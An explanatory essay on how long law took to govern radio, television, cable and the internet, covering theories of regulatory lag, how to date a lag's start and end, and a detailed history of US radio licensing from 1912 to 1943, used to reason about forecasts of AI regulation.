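# How long institutions took to govern radio, television, cable and the internet, and what that predicts for AI

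## The claim that law lags behind technology

Governance lag is the number of years between a technology's deployment and a stated milestone in its governance, such as the first statute that applies to it. People who forecast the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from past lags. Radio, broadcast television, cable television and the internet each ran for some years before they had working governance, meaning that a body with secure legal authority applied rules to the main use and enforced them against the major companies. Predicting AI's lag from these four requires an explanation of why lags happen, because without one the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

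### Who makes the rules, and for what

In the United States, a statute is a law passed by a legislature, which at the federal level is Congress. Legislators often write a statute in general terms and leave the detail to an agency, a specialised public body. The agency issues rules, which bind companies much as a statute does, as long as the agency stays within the power Congress gave it. A court ruling settles a dispute between particular parties, but to settle it the judges may have to decide what a statute means or whether an agency had the power it used. Judges can therefore extend an old statute to a new technology, or strip an agency of its authority, without a vote in Congress.

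In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) illustrate the division of labour between courts, legislatures and agencies with a self-driving car on a highway whose speed limit legislators wrote for human drivers. A court can hold that the limit applies to the self-driving car, but it has no general power to write a better rule. The legislature can write one but lacks the expertise. The road-safety agency knows about roads but may know little about robots.

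The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appears in all four histories. Congress created it in 1934 to regulate interstate communication by wire and radio. The president nominates its commissioners and the Senate confirms them. The commissioners issue licences, write rules and can fine those who break them.

Radio sends signals through the air on electromagnetic waves. It first carried Morse code between ships and shore, and from about 1920 it carried sound to the general public. Broadcast television uses the same kind of waves to send moving pictures from a station to every set in range. Cable television brings channels to paying households by wire, and began in the late 1940s in American towns with poor reception. The internet is a worldwide network of computer networks that exchange data using common technical standards, and opened to general commercial use in the 1990s.

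### Three theories of lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed the idea of "cultural lag" in 1922. He separated a society's material culture (its machines, buildings and raw materials) from its adaptive culture (the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to material things). Invention usually changes material culture first, and until the laws follow, people live under arrangements that suited the old conditions better.

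Ogburn measured the lag between a change in material conditions and the matching change in law by dating both and subtracting, a method most people still use. His main case was workplace injury. By about 1915, American states had adopted workmen's compensation laws, under which injured workers received payment almost automatically instead of having to sue. Ogburn thought the country had needed such laws since some point between 1850 and 1870. That puts the lag at 45 to 65 years, and he called it about half a century.

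Ogburn measured the lag from when he judged that society needed a new law, not from the first sale of a steam engine. That starting date gave him the most trouble, because he had to infer it from indirect signs: fewer than 3,000 miles of railroad in operation in 1840, an 1841 lawsuit in which an employer first used the defence of "common employment", and the 1870 census, the earliest with usable figures on occupations. He was more tentative about forests. He thought conservation should have begun around 1875, found no real policy before 1904, and settled on a lag of "at least a quarter of a century".

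Measuring how far law lags from the date a law was "needed" depends on an opinion about when it was needed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept of cultural lag, reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective, but it stayed plausible because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides.

Ogburn expected some lags to be too short to matter and others to last for decades. He predicted no standard length and insisted on measuring each one. His explanations suggest that lags would last longer when state legislatures met only every two years, when a harm fell on one class but the whole society had to agree to the remedy, or when people were emotionally attached to old institutions. He also expected inventions to accumulate faster and faster, so that lags would "pile up". This would mean more lags at once but not longer ones, except perhaps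 when a backlog of problems delayed legislatures.

The British scholar David Collingridge examined delay from the point of view of the people who have to decide. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the dilemma from his 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". Collingridge attributed this later difficulty to entrenchment, meaning that other investments, habits and institutions have grown up around the technology and must change along with it.

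In Collingridge's account, the length of a lag depends on the kind of technology, not particularly on the century. He listed features that make a mistake hard to undo, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle, so it is uncertain how far the list applies to a broadcasting station or a website. Because knowledge of harm and entrenchment both grow with use, the theory also implies that a technology left ungoverned in its first years may stay ungoverned for a long time. It gives no reason to expect lags to lengthen from one technology to the next, unless the later ones become entrenched faster.

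The third theory does predict growth. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in 2011 that emerging technologies were developing at an accelerating pace while legal institutions were, if anything, slowing down. He blamed legislative gridlock, slow courts, and "ossification" in agencies, where rule-making becomes more rigid as procedural demands accumulate. As a result, he argued, some problems were governed by obsolete rules and others had no meaningful oversight. Writers on technology now call this the pacing problem, and even Crootof and Ard, who dispute its importance, credit Marchant with the most definitive statement of regulatory lag. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes continuous calls on lawmakers to "future proof" the legal system.

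Marchant's thesis conflates two quantities that a forecaster has to keep apart, the lag in years and how far the technology moves during those years. If lawmakers always take six years to respond, a technology that doubles in capability every two years will be eight times as capable when the law arrives, and one that doubles every year will be sixty-four times as capable. The gap between technology and law is much larger in the second case, although the lag is the same. So a history of constant lags would count against the claim that lawmaking has slowed, but not against the claim that technology now moves further before the law responds.

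### What the critics object to

All three theories picture law and technology as runners on one track, with law behind. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objected that the picture treats both as things at a measurable stage of progress, and that nobody had explained why this was a sensible way to see them. She found four separate complaints underneath the talk of lagging:

- People want a special law, to ban, restrict or encourage something new.
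- Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies to the new thing.
- An existing rule catches conduct it should leave alone, or misses conduct it should catch.
- A rule rests on a premise that no longer holds.

A technology can raise one of these problems without the others, and each takes a different amount of time to resolve. When railways came to Illinois, judges had to decide whether a line was more like a public highway or private property, because the answer affected who paid for injured animals. The state's supreme court first chose the highway and later decided the opposite, and the railroad won both times. The problem was legal uncertainty rather than a slow legislature, and a court ruling could have ended it, though these conflicting rulings did not.

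Dates of new legal text can mislead for the same reason. The federal rules on exchanging evidence before trial, drafted in the 1930s, listed documents, papers, books, letters and photographs. A 1970 amendment added computer data, but this shows only that rule-makers thought the point needed clearing up. Computer records may already have been covered, so the years between the first business computer and 1970 do not necessarily measure a lag in the law.

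Aspray and Doty (2023), in *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?*, examine the same belief, which they call "the outpacing argument". They treat it more fairly than most critics do, setting out twelve arguments in its favour before giving seven criticisms. The twelve arguments concern particular weaknesses of policy making, mainly in the United States. The paper also asks why people associate the outpacing argument so closely with information and communication technologies. Radio, television, cable and the internet are all technologies of this kind, so these four cases come from the field where complaints of lag are most common. They also come mostly from one country, and may not represent technology in general.

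Crootof and Ard reject the claim most fully, arguing that most existing law already applies to most new technology and that real regulatory lags are the exception. In their example, whoever invents the first "thingamabob" must follow commercial law to sell it and will face a lawsuit for hitting someone with it. When it is unclear whether an old rule applies, courts and agencies overwhelmingly prefer to extend it by analogy rather than make a new one. Their coursebook *Technology Law* (2025) explains that the opposite impression persists because scholars study the cases where law fell short, and hardly anyone writes about the new car model that falls under last year's speed limit.

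This selection effect limits what the four media can support. Radio and the internet are famous in legal history partly because governing them was a struggle, so their lags are probably longer than those of a typical invention. This may be less of a problem for AI, because if AI is also a hard case, other hard cases are the right comparison. But the assumption that AI is a hard case needs support beyond the four histories.

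Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, adds a reason to doubt that legal lag is inherent to a technology. She argues that a feature of a new technology unsettles the law only where earlier lawmakers and judges shaped the law in a way that makes that feature matter. The lag then depends on both the technology and the existing law, so the same technology could face a long lag in one country and almost none in another.

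### Why the objection changes the count

Suppose a device goes on sale in 2000 and an old consumer-protection statute already covers it. The agency that enforces the statute brings its first case against a major seller in 2003, and the legislature passes a law specifically for the device in 2020. The lag is zero years if measured to the first rule that applied, three years to the first enforcement, and twenty years to the special law. A forecaster who used the twenty-year figure to predict two lawless decades would be wrong, because buyers had legal protection all along.

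Older law can only shorten the time before a technology is first regulated, so a list of new statutes overstates that time whenever an older statute already covered the technology.

Measuring the lag by new statutes can also distort a trend. As statutes accumulate, an existing agency and law are more likely to roughly fit a new technology. Legislators who have a usable old law feel less pressure to pass a new one. The first new statute may therefore take longer in the cases where some form of governance came quickest, and the measure would then show Marchant's growing gap whether or not it existed.

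### When old law fails

Even when an old statute could cover a new technology, the lag is not necessarily zero. Crootof and Ard collect cases in which old rules failed to handle new technology. In 1916 a federal court in Montana considered a statute that let the government seize wagons carrying liquor into prohibited areas. It held that the statute did not cover a smuggler's car, although a reading based on the statute's purpose could have gone the other way. Diplomats made a similar mistake in 1930 and again in 1936, when they required submarines, like surface warships, to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. Submarines have no room for passengers. The rule applied on paper from the start, but navies widely ignored it in the Second World War.

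Agencies can also misread the statutes they enforce. In 1995 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took the position that the Americans with Disabilities Act already protected people who had a genetic risk of disease but no symptoms. On Bennett Moses's reading, the Supreme Court implicitly rejected that view. Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008. Measuring the lag only up to the agency's announcement would have made it seem far too short.

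Sometimes old law applies and the courts enforce it, but it still does little good. Ogburn knew that injured workers before 1915 could sue for negligence, and that several states had amended the rules in their favour. But of 902 accidents that New York's labour department investigated, 397 workers had received nothing, and another 304 had recovered less than half of what they lost in wages and expenses. This is his best answer to the critics, given a century before they wrote, because it shows that a law can apply before it works.

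Old law that applies to a new technology may later stop applying to it. People may rely on a statute for years before someone with enough at stake challenges it and a judge reads it narrowly. American radio lost most of its regulation this way in 1926, when a federal court found that the Radio Act of 1912 did not give the government the power it had been using.

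## Choosing when the clock starts and stops

The best-known figure for how long American radio went without regulation is 20 years, from a chart that *The New York Times* published in 2023. VideoAge International, a television trade magazine, reports the chart's figures as 60 years for railroads, 20 for radio, 5 for television and 4 for nuclear energy. The decline is weak evidence that lawmakers have become faster, because VideoAge gives no start or end dates and describes the numbers both as the time governments take to create an agency and as the time before a regulation is in place. Those dates can be very different, and Congress never created an agency for television because the FCC already existed.

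Radio's interval is the easiest to reconstruct. The engineer Reginald Fessenden broadcast voice and music from Brant Rock, Massachusetts, on Christmas Eve 1906, according to an archived FCC history page. The FCC's *Celebrating 100 Years of Commercial Radio* dates the Radio Act, which created the FCC's forerunner, the Federal Radio Commission, to February 23, 1927, 20 years and two months later. But almost no one in the general public could have heard Fessenden. A Dartmouth research guide quotes the FCC's view that the first commercial broadcast, as most people recognise it, came on November 2, 1920, when Westinghouse's Pittsburgh station KDKA read out the presidential election returns. The Radio Act followed a little over six years after that broadcast.

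The end date is open to argument too, because Congress had already passed a radio licensing law in 1912. Three possible starts and two possible ends give radio six different lags, in years:

| Start | To the Radio Act of 1912 | To the Radio Act of 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| First voice transmission (December 1900) | 11.6 | 26.2 |
| First reported broadcast of voice and music (December 1906) | 5.6 | 20.2 |
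| First commercial broadcast (November 1920) | −8.2 | 6.3 |

The negative number means a law covering radio existed eight years before commercial broadcasting began. Full dates are worth using for lags this short because subtracting calendar years would turn 6.3 years into 7.

The other numbers in the chart are probably counted from other kinds of event. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) dates the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, to 1887. Sixty years earlier, in 1827, Maryland chartered the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, which did not carry paying passengers until 1830. Nuclear energy's 4 matches the time from the first controlled chain reaction in 1942 to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Counting from the first American commercial reactor, in 1957, would give a lag of about minus eleven years. The starting point for television's 5 is harder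 to guess, since the FCC was already seven years old when commercial television began in 1941.

If these reconstructions are right, the chart dates railroads from a company charter, radio from a demonstration and nuclear energy from a laboratory experiment. These different starting points could account for all of the apparent speeding up.

### Where to start

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they study how long patients survive. Columbia Public Health's *Time-To-Event Data Analysis* advises researchers to define the event, the starting point and the time scale before they begin their analysis. The *Glossary* for the statistics program Stata puts time zero at the moment when the event first became possible. That moment is fairly clear for a cancer's recurrence, because a tumour cannot recur until a surgeon has removed it. It is much less clear for a law, because a legislature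 can pass one before the technology is on sale, as Congress did with nuclear power.

The statistician Paul Allison includes among his criteria that researchers should prefer the starting point most strongly related to when the event happens, according to teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh. Time since surgery usually predicts recurrence better than the patient's age does, so it is the better clock. A researcher can check this with hundreds of patients but not with four media, so the choice of start here has to rest on argument, and it depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

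Starting the clock at invention suits Collingridge's question of how long a society had to steer a technology while it was still easy to change. But inventions sit unused for very different lengths of time. Gross et al. (2018) found that a range of energy technologies took anywhere from 20 to almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread deployment. If lawmakers had acted on each one in the year it became widespread, the lags would still differ by up to half a century, for reasons unrelated to lawmaking. Invention dates are also uncertain. Fessenden had already transmitted a voice in 1900, and some radio historians doubt that his 1906 broadcast took place, because the main account of it is a letter he wrote a quarter of a century later.

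The first commercial service leaves better records, such as a licence, a price or an advertisement, and is roughly when ordinary customers begin to depend on the technology. People still argue about which service came first, but the answer changes the lag less. In 1945 the National Association of Broadcasters declared the Detroit station WWJ ten and a half weeks older than KDKA, and United States Early Radio History, a website on the period, describes the claims as still being sorted out. Moving the start from KDKA to WWJ would lengthen radio's lag by 0.2 years, compared with 14 years for moving it to Fessenden.

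This start is weak because it leaves out everything people did with the technology before anyone sold it. *100 years of voice*, from ARRL, the American association of amateur radio operators, describes hobbyists who experimented for most of those 14 years and could relay messages from coast to coast. Academic researchers likewise used the internet long before shops did. A law aimed at such early users can produce a negative lag, which usually doesn't mean that lawmakers foresaw the commercial service.

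A third option is to start the clock when a set share of households has the technology, say a tenth or a quarter. This skips the years when there was little to govern. But the choice of share is a judgment call, and the data may not go back far enough to show when a technology reached it. Railroads and nuclear plants have no household share. This method also makes the lag depend on how fast people adopt the technology. The clock starts sooner for a quickly adopted technology, which can then look neglected for longer than a slower one even if lawmakers treated both the same way. Speed of adoption is better compared separately.

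Starting the clock at the first recognised harm is closest to what Ogburn did, and it suits the question of how quickly lawmakers respond to a known problem. A commenter on *regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a collection of such estimates on the forum LessWrong, wanted to learn how political systems cope with new threats. He therefore preferred to start the clock for drones at the first major military use, or when a civilian could cheaply buy one capable of an assassination, rather than when consumer drones went on sale.

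Starting the clock when a harm became plain is reasonable for his purpose, but it is hard to use in forecasting. People disagree about when a harm became plain, as Ogburn's critics complained. This starting point also tends to produce short lags, since public recognition of a harm is often what gets a law passed. And a technology that lawmakers regulated before anyone was hurt has no start date, so the record would omit the quickest responses.

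The first commercial service seems the least bad starting point for comparing radio, television, cable and the internet. All four have one, and its date does not depend on anyone's opinion of what the law should have done.

### Where to stop

The end of a lag must be an event that two people with the same documents would date the same way. Four milestones are useful, and each can be checked with a yes-or-no question.

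| Milestone | Question | Evidence that settles a disputed date |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | Did a binding statute or regulation apply to the technology on this date, whatever its authors had in mind? | The text, and any case or order in which a court or agency applied it |
| Secure authority | Did a public body have legal power over the main use, under a clear statute or a court ruling in its favour? | The wording of the statute, and the highest court's ruling on any challenge |
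| Working governance | Had that body applied rules to the main use and enforced them against major companies? | Licences refused, fines paid, orders obeyed |
| Lasting settlement | Did the basic design then stand for at least ten years? | Later statutes and rulings that changed, or left alone, who regulates and on what basis |

The first rule is the easiest milestone to reach, and a general law can reach it before the technology exists. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on the future of European AI governance, quotes an expert who argues that regulation does not always lag, because laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation are technology neutral, meaning that they apply to whatever tool a company uses. The expert is right if the clock stops at the first rule, although such a rule may go unenforced.

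The Radio Act of 1912 let the secretary of commerce and labor license stations. *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), an American Historical Association pamphlet from a discussion series for American soldiers, explains that this power was too weak to prevent the "babel of the air" of the mid-1920s, when stations drowned each other out. So in 1925 radio had a first rule but not yet working governance.

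Secure authority is the milestone people most often date too early, because agencies claim powers before courts confirm them. For example, the 1887 statute required railroads to charge reasonable rates, and the Interstate Commerce Commission thought this let it replace an unreasonable rate with one of its own. The Supreme Court held in 1897 that it did not, and Congress gave the commission that power in 1906. If rates are the main thing a railroad regulator controls, secure authority came 79 years after the Baltimore and Ohio's charter, rather than the 60 shown in the chart. When a statute is unclear and a court later sides with the agency, the ruling is the right date to use, because companies had a reason to resist until then.

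The hard part of judging whether governance is working is identifying the technology's main use, because a body might have firm control over minor uses and none over what most customers do with it. The main use is best judged by where most of the users or revenue were at the time, not by what the technology later became. A single fine against a tiny operator is not enough to pass the test.

A settlement can be confirmed as lasting only after ten years, so one that began working in 2020 cannot be confirmed before 2030, however solid it looks. Replacing an agency does not necessarily break a settlement. Congress abolished the Federal Radio Commission in 1934, after seven years, but it moved the licensing system to the FCC largely intact, so the basic design continued.

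The choice of endpoint can matter more than the choice of starting point. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, recounts that armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915. The Geneva Protocol banned their use in 1925, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. The lag is 10 years if the clock stops at the Protocol and 78 if it stops at the Convention. The paper compares these intervals with the time available to govern advanced AI, but warns that the treaty intervals are observed while the AI window is a conjecture.

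Some technologies will not have reached a milestone when the forecaster collects the data. Statisticians call these cases censored, and they should be recorded as minimums, such as "at least 30 years". Leaving them out makes the average too short. Suppose two technologies reached working governance after 5 and 7 years, and a third is still ungoverned after 30. The average of the two finished cases is 6 years, but the average of all three must be at least 14. Columbia Public Health notes that the standard methods assume censored subjects have the same chance of a later event as everyone else. That is doubtful here, because a technology still ungoverned after 30 years is probably harder to govern than those already governed.

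### What other indicators measure

Researchers have proposed other clocks, mostly for AI. The most detailed is for embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) splits the delay into three parts. Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see where companies deploy the machines and what happens to people's work. One measure of it is reporting latency, the delay before deployments show up in the data. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of support for affected workers.

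Under Liu's definition, public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the lag, but a formal regulatory review does, even if it never produces a rule. Liu's clock can therefore stop much earlier than the four milestones would allow, and it also starts later.

Suppose a company sells a warehouse robot in 2030 and no older law covers it. Officials verify its effects on workers in 2034 and open a formal review in 2035. A rule arrives in 2038, and the regulator first enforces it against major companies in 2040. Liu's observational lag is four years, and the institutional response takes one. Counting from the sale, the first rule takes eight years and working governance takes ten. Comparing Liu's one year for robots with the chart's 20 for radio would make government look twenty times faster, but the two figures measure different intervals.

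Liu's scheme improves on older ways of dating a harm because it would let governments set the trigger in advance. In his example, a review might start when robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. These thresholds are illustrative, and he has not validated them. He also wants to track what share of deployments the reports cover, since a regulator that knows about only a few machines can respond to those quickly and miss the rest. Nobody collected such reports for radio in 1920, so the scheme can be applied only to future technologies, not to the historical cases.

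Much of the other data on AI governance consists of counts of documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 American federal documents on AI, some enacted and some only proposed, and compares how often they mention each sector with how vulnerable 272 experts thought it was. Finance was rated extremely vulnerable to 17 of 24 kinds of risk, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad area of risk mentioned it. The paper calls this a measure of attention. Its database mostly leaves out general laws, many of which apply to banks, so treating the low count as a lag in governance would repeat the mistake of ignoring older law.

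The same paper gives one duration, the time from proposal to enactment, which reached 664 days in the longest example. This covers only the last part of the lag because it omits the years before anyone drafted a bill. The 664-day case was a provision on research fellowships at the National Weather Service that listed AI as a possible research topic, so it is weak evidence of how long a safeguard for AI would take.

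Counting laws also doesn't show whether the laws do any good. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation, distinguishes what a regulator does, how companies behave and what happens to the underlying problem, and he thinks the last is almost always the best thing to measure. Working governance comes closer to measuring that because it requires enforcement. It doesn't require a particular outcome, since people often disagree about outcomes. Any listener could hear radio stations interfering with each other, but people do not agree on what a well-governed internet would look like, and a milestone that depends on their agreeing could never have a date.

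### Mistakes that change the number

The simplest mistake is to count a law as secure authority when it later fails in court. If judges decide that a statute never gave an agency the power it was using, the agency did not have secure authority in the meantime, even if many companies obeyed. The date of the first rule can still stand if the statute validly covered some part of the technology. If a legislature instead repeals a working system, the original lag stands because the system was real, although the settlement may turn out not to have lasted.

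It is also easy to pick the start after seeing the answer. Four starts and four ends allow 16 lags for each technology. Someone who chose a different pair for each of the four media could assemble 65,536 histories (16⁴), some showing lags that grow and others showing lags that shrink. The *Times* chart has this weakness. Counting radio from 1920 changes the series from 60, 20, 5 and 4 to 60, 6, 5 and 4, which removes most of the improvement after the railroads. Ideally a forecaster would fix the start, the end and the country before looking up any dates. But most people already know roughly when these laws passed, so it probably matters more to report how the result changes under other choices.

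Each country's lag needs its own start and end dates. In the discussion under the 2013 notes, one participant counted 23 years from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the American Air Commerce Act of 1926. He then brought in British rules from 1920 and Soviet rules from 1921, and concluded that a lag of 17 to 23 years was a decent estimate. The 17-year figure runs from an American flight to a British law. It doesn't measure how long Congress took, and it measures how long Parliament took only if British flying also began in 1903. A forecaster can use the earliest law in any country as the milestone, but has to do so for every technology.

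The hardest case to time is a government that chose to wait. The 2013 notes separate lag, the wait for rules on something people already use, from "regulatory delay", the wait for permission to use something new. Neither term covers a regulator who considers a technology and decides to leave it alone. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* calls this a "planned and constructive lag", in which regulators wait until they understand the technology and its form has settled. *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation* (2026), a brief from the James Madison Institute, a think tank, goes further. It presents trying first and regulating later as the normal American method, in which the country spreads a technology, deals with proven harms as they appear and then generalises the policies that work.

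This defence is hard to verify because plain inaction looks much the same afterwards, and the institute describes the method as "rarely articulated". A workable rule is to accept a decision not to regulate only when a body that could have acted made it publicly on a known date, as when an agency issues an order declining to take up a technology or a legislature votes to forbid rules. The clock to working governance should keep running through such a period, because users went without rules. But the years after the decision are poor evidence of how fast an institution can move, since a legislature that waited twenty years on purpose might need only two once it changed its mind.

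## Radio, from ship telegraphy to the Federal Radio Commission

When KDKA went on the air in 1920, American radio had been under a federal licensing law for eight years. The same law was still in force in 1926, when dozens of stations were switching to whatever frequency they liked. The length of the regulatory lag depends on why this law, which formally covered broadcasting, could not control it.

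### A law for Morse code

Shipping lines began to fit wireless telegraph sets around 1900, and Congress first legislated about ten years later. Its act of June 1910 required certain ships to carry radio equipment but did not require station licences.

The Titanic sank in April 1912, and Congress passed the Radio Act that August. Wikipedia's *Radio Act of 1912* traces the bill to the investigations that followed the sinking. The United States had also agreed in international treaties to limit interference between stations, which gave Congress another reason to act.

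U.S. Congress (1912) made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the secretary of commerce and labor. Offenders could be fined up to $500 and lose their equipment. The Act itself set out nineteen regulations, including rules that every station give distress calls priority and that private stations keep off wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which were reserved for the government. (A station's wavelength determines its frequency, and two stations interfere when their frequencies are too close.) The last regulation, which made sense for telegrams but little sense for broadcasts such as concerts, made it an offence to reveal a radio message to anyone except its addressee.

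Congress had written the detailed rules itself, so it left the secretary almost nothing to decide. The House committee that recommended the bill wanted a register, and compared the licences to the papers the government issued to more than 25,000 merchant ships. In October 1912 the attorney general advised the secretary that he had "no general regulative power" over radio. This arrangement worked well enough while most operators sent short messages to a single receiver and rarely interfered with each other.

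### Too many stations

Westinghouse started KDKA to give people a reason to buy its radio receivers. The number of broadcasting stations rose from 28 at the end of 1921 to 576 a year later (Hazlett, 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*). The Department of Commerce had made broadcasting a separate class of licence in September 1921 and put the whole class on one wavelength, 360 metres, so neighbouring stations had to take turns broadcasting.

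Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, began refusing new licences and asked Congress for more power. A 1922 radio conference had already recommended giving him that power, according to the department's Radio Service Bulletin (1922). In *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation* (January 1923), Hoover called the situation "simply intolerable". He could not spread the stations out properly because the 1912 Act reserved the wavelengths he wanted to use.

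Hoover first lost in court to Intercity Radio, which had sent telegrams by wireless between New York and other cities since January 1920. Its licence ran out in November 1921, and Hoover would not renew it because he could find no wavelength on which it would not interfere with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order that he issue the licence. The judges relied on the attorney general's opinion of 1912 and on the House committee's report. They held that any applicant who met the Act's conditions had a right to a licence, and that the secretary's only discretion was to choose the wavelength that would cause least interference. The government had known about this weakness since the attorney general's opinion, which came two months after the Act passed and eight years before KDKA began broadcasting.

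In 1923 Hoover used the power the judges had left him to spread broadcasters over about 70 channels, giving the clearest ones to the larger companies. When the channels filled up, he made stations share hours, then processed new applications very slowly, and finally defied the ruling by refusing to grant any. New broadcasters had to buy an existing station, and the department let them keep its frequency. The *Chicago Tribune* paid $50,000 for a local station in 1924. In September 1926 the telephone company AT&T sold its New York station to the Radio Corporation of America for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency.

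This improvised system held for about three years and probably delayed a proper one. Hoover later recalled congressional committee members saying, "it is working well, so why bother?" Members of Congress introduced dozens of radio bills from 1921 onwards, three of which passed one house and died in the other.

### The licence that bound nobody

Zenith, a Chicago radio company, had a licence to broadcast on Thursday nights between ten and midnight, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other hours on a different wavelength, and the government prosecuted. On April 16, 1926, the federal district court in northern Illinois ruled for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*.

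Judge Wilkerson reasoned that Congress had written the regulations into the Act and had given the secretary no power to add more. Even if the Act let the secretary divide hours between Zenith and General Electric, it gave him no standard for choosing between them, and giving an official such arbitrary power might be unconstitutional. He also reasoned that a criminal statute must be clear before anyone can be punished under it.

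The ruling was narrow. Wilkerson accepted that one of the Act's regulations prohibited Zenith's broadcasts, with a penalty of $100, but the government had prosecuted under a different section with a larger penalty. But he also cast doubt on the secretary's control of wavelengths, which the appeals court in Washington had upheld three years earlier. Hoover asked the Justice Department which court was right. On July 8, 1926, the acting attorney general, William Donovan, sided with Wilkerson.

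After that, a station still needed a licence, but the secretary had to give one to any qualified applicant and could not use it to restrict the station's frequency, power or hours. Interference depends on all three. Hazlett quotes a December 1926 magazine report that about 75 new stations had come on the air since July and a similar number had changed wavelength.

The 1912 Act was still in force, and its wording covered broadcasting. A 1929 opinion by Wilkerson, available on vLex, describes the Act as aimed mainly at telegraphy but worded broadly enough to include the transmission of speech. However, Congress had designed the Act for a situation in which officials never had to refuse anyone a license.

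### A commission with the missing powers

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Radio Act of 1927 on February 23, after legislators had argued for years about who should control the licences. Representative Wallace White wanted the secretary of commerce to do it, and Senator Clarence Dill wanted an independent commission. They compromised on a Federal Radio Commission, with one member from each of five regions, that would hold the licensing power for a year and then hand it to the secretary. Congress kept extending the commission's power beyond the first year and never transferred it to the secretary.

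The new Act corrected the defects the courts had found. The commission could refuse an applicant and set a station's frequency, power and hours. It also had a standard to apply, the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", which met Wilkerson's objection that Congress had given the secretary none. Licences lasted three years at most. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Radio Act of 1927*, stations could use the airwaves but the public owned them.

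The commission got its legal powers well before it had the staff to use them. In late 1927 only one of its sitting members had Senate confirmation, according to the Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1928). The Senate confirmed four others on March 30, 1928, and the commission had no regular engineering division until that August. The trade magazine Radio Broadcast (1928) complained in July that explaining the technical side to new commissioners was wasting a lot of time.

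The Federal Radio Commission made its first real reallocation, a general one, in 1928. The year before, it had ordered stations back to the frequencies Hoover had assigned them, which restored some order but changed little. Before the 1928 change, Congress told the commission to share licences fairly among the five regions, after complaints that the South had too few. The engineers' plan, as Radio Broadcast described it, allowed 137 stations in each region, or 685 in all. The commission adopted its own version, General Order 40, at the end of August 1928, and stations moved to their new frequencies on November 11.

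Large and small companies fought back. In *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co* (1929), the government sued to stop a company that was threatening to broadcast after the commission had refused it a licence. The company argued that the 1927 Act was invalid, but Wilkerson, who had ruled for Zenith three years earlier, ruled for the government.

General Electric did better when it objected to the hours the commission had allowed its station in Schenectady, New York. The appeals court took its side, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the commission's appeal in 1930. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, the 1927 Act let the appeals court take new evidence and substitute its own decision. The justices therefore regarded it as a kind of senior regulator whose rulings they had no jurisdiction to review. Congress changed the appeal rules in 1930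 so that judges could review only questions of law and had to accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1933 in *Nelson Brothers*.

The Communications Act of 1934 kept the public interest standard and the appeal rules with only minor changes, and the FCC later used it to license television stations too.

The national networks were still outside the rules. By the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to one of three networks, and network stations used 97% of night-time broadcasting power. Because the FCC did not license networks, it announced in 1941 that it would refuse licences to stations that signed certain kinds of network contract. One target was the clause that barred affiliates from carrying other networks' programmes. Such clauses had kept many listeners from hearing the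 1939 World Series, which the smallest network had bought the rights to broadcast. NBC and CBS sued, but on May 10, 1943, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* and held that the FCC's powers went beyond engineering and technical matters.

### Was there a lag at all?

Much of the law that mattered to broadcasters already existed, and the Federal Judicial Center collects cases in which federal judges applied it to radio. In 1931 the Supreme Court decided that a hotel which piped broadcasts into its guest rooms was "performing" the music under the Copyright Act of 1909. In 1934 a judge held that a Kansas City station could be liable for a defamatory remark in a programme from New York, although the station could not have stopped it in time. The lag in governing radio was therefore close to zero for copyright and defamation. It seems most obvious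 for interference between stations, but economists and historians disagree even about that.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that federal licensing was a mistake. Officials had justified it by saying that frequencies were scarce, and Coase replied that nearly everything is scarce. Two people can't use one field as a wheat farm and a car park at the same time, and the usual solution is for someone to own the field. If Congress had created ownership rights in frequencies and let people trade them, prices would have determined who broadcast. He thought lawmakers missed this because they didn't understand the problem.

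If Coase was right, the 6.3 years from KDKA to the 1927 Act measure how long Congress took to adopt the wrong policy, and a shorter lag would not have been an improvement. By his standard, the government did not solve the problem until it began selling rights to frequencies.

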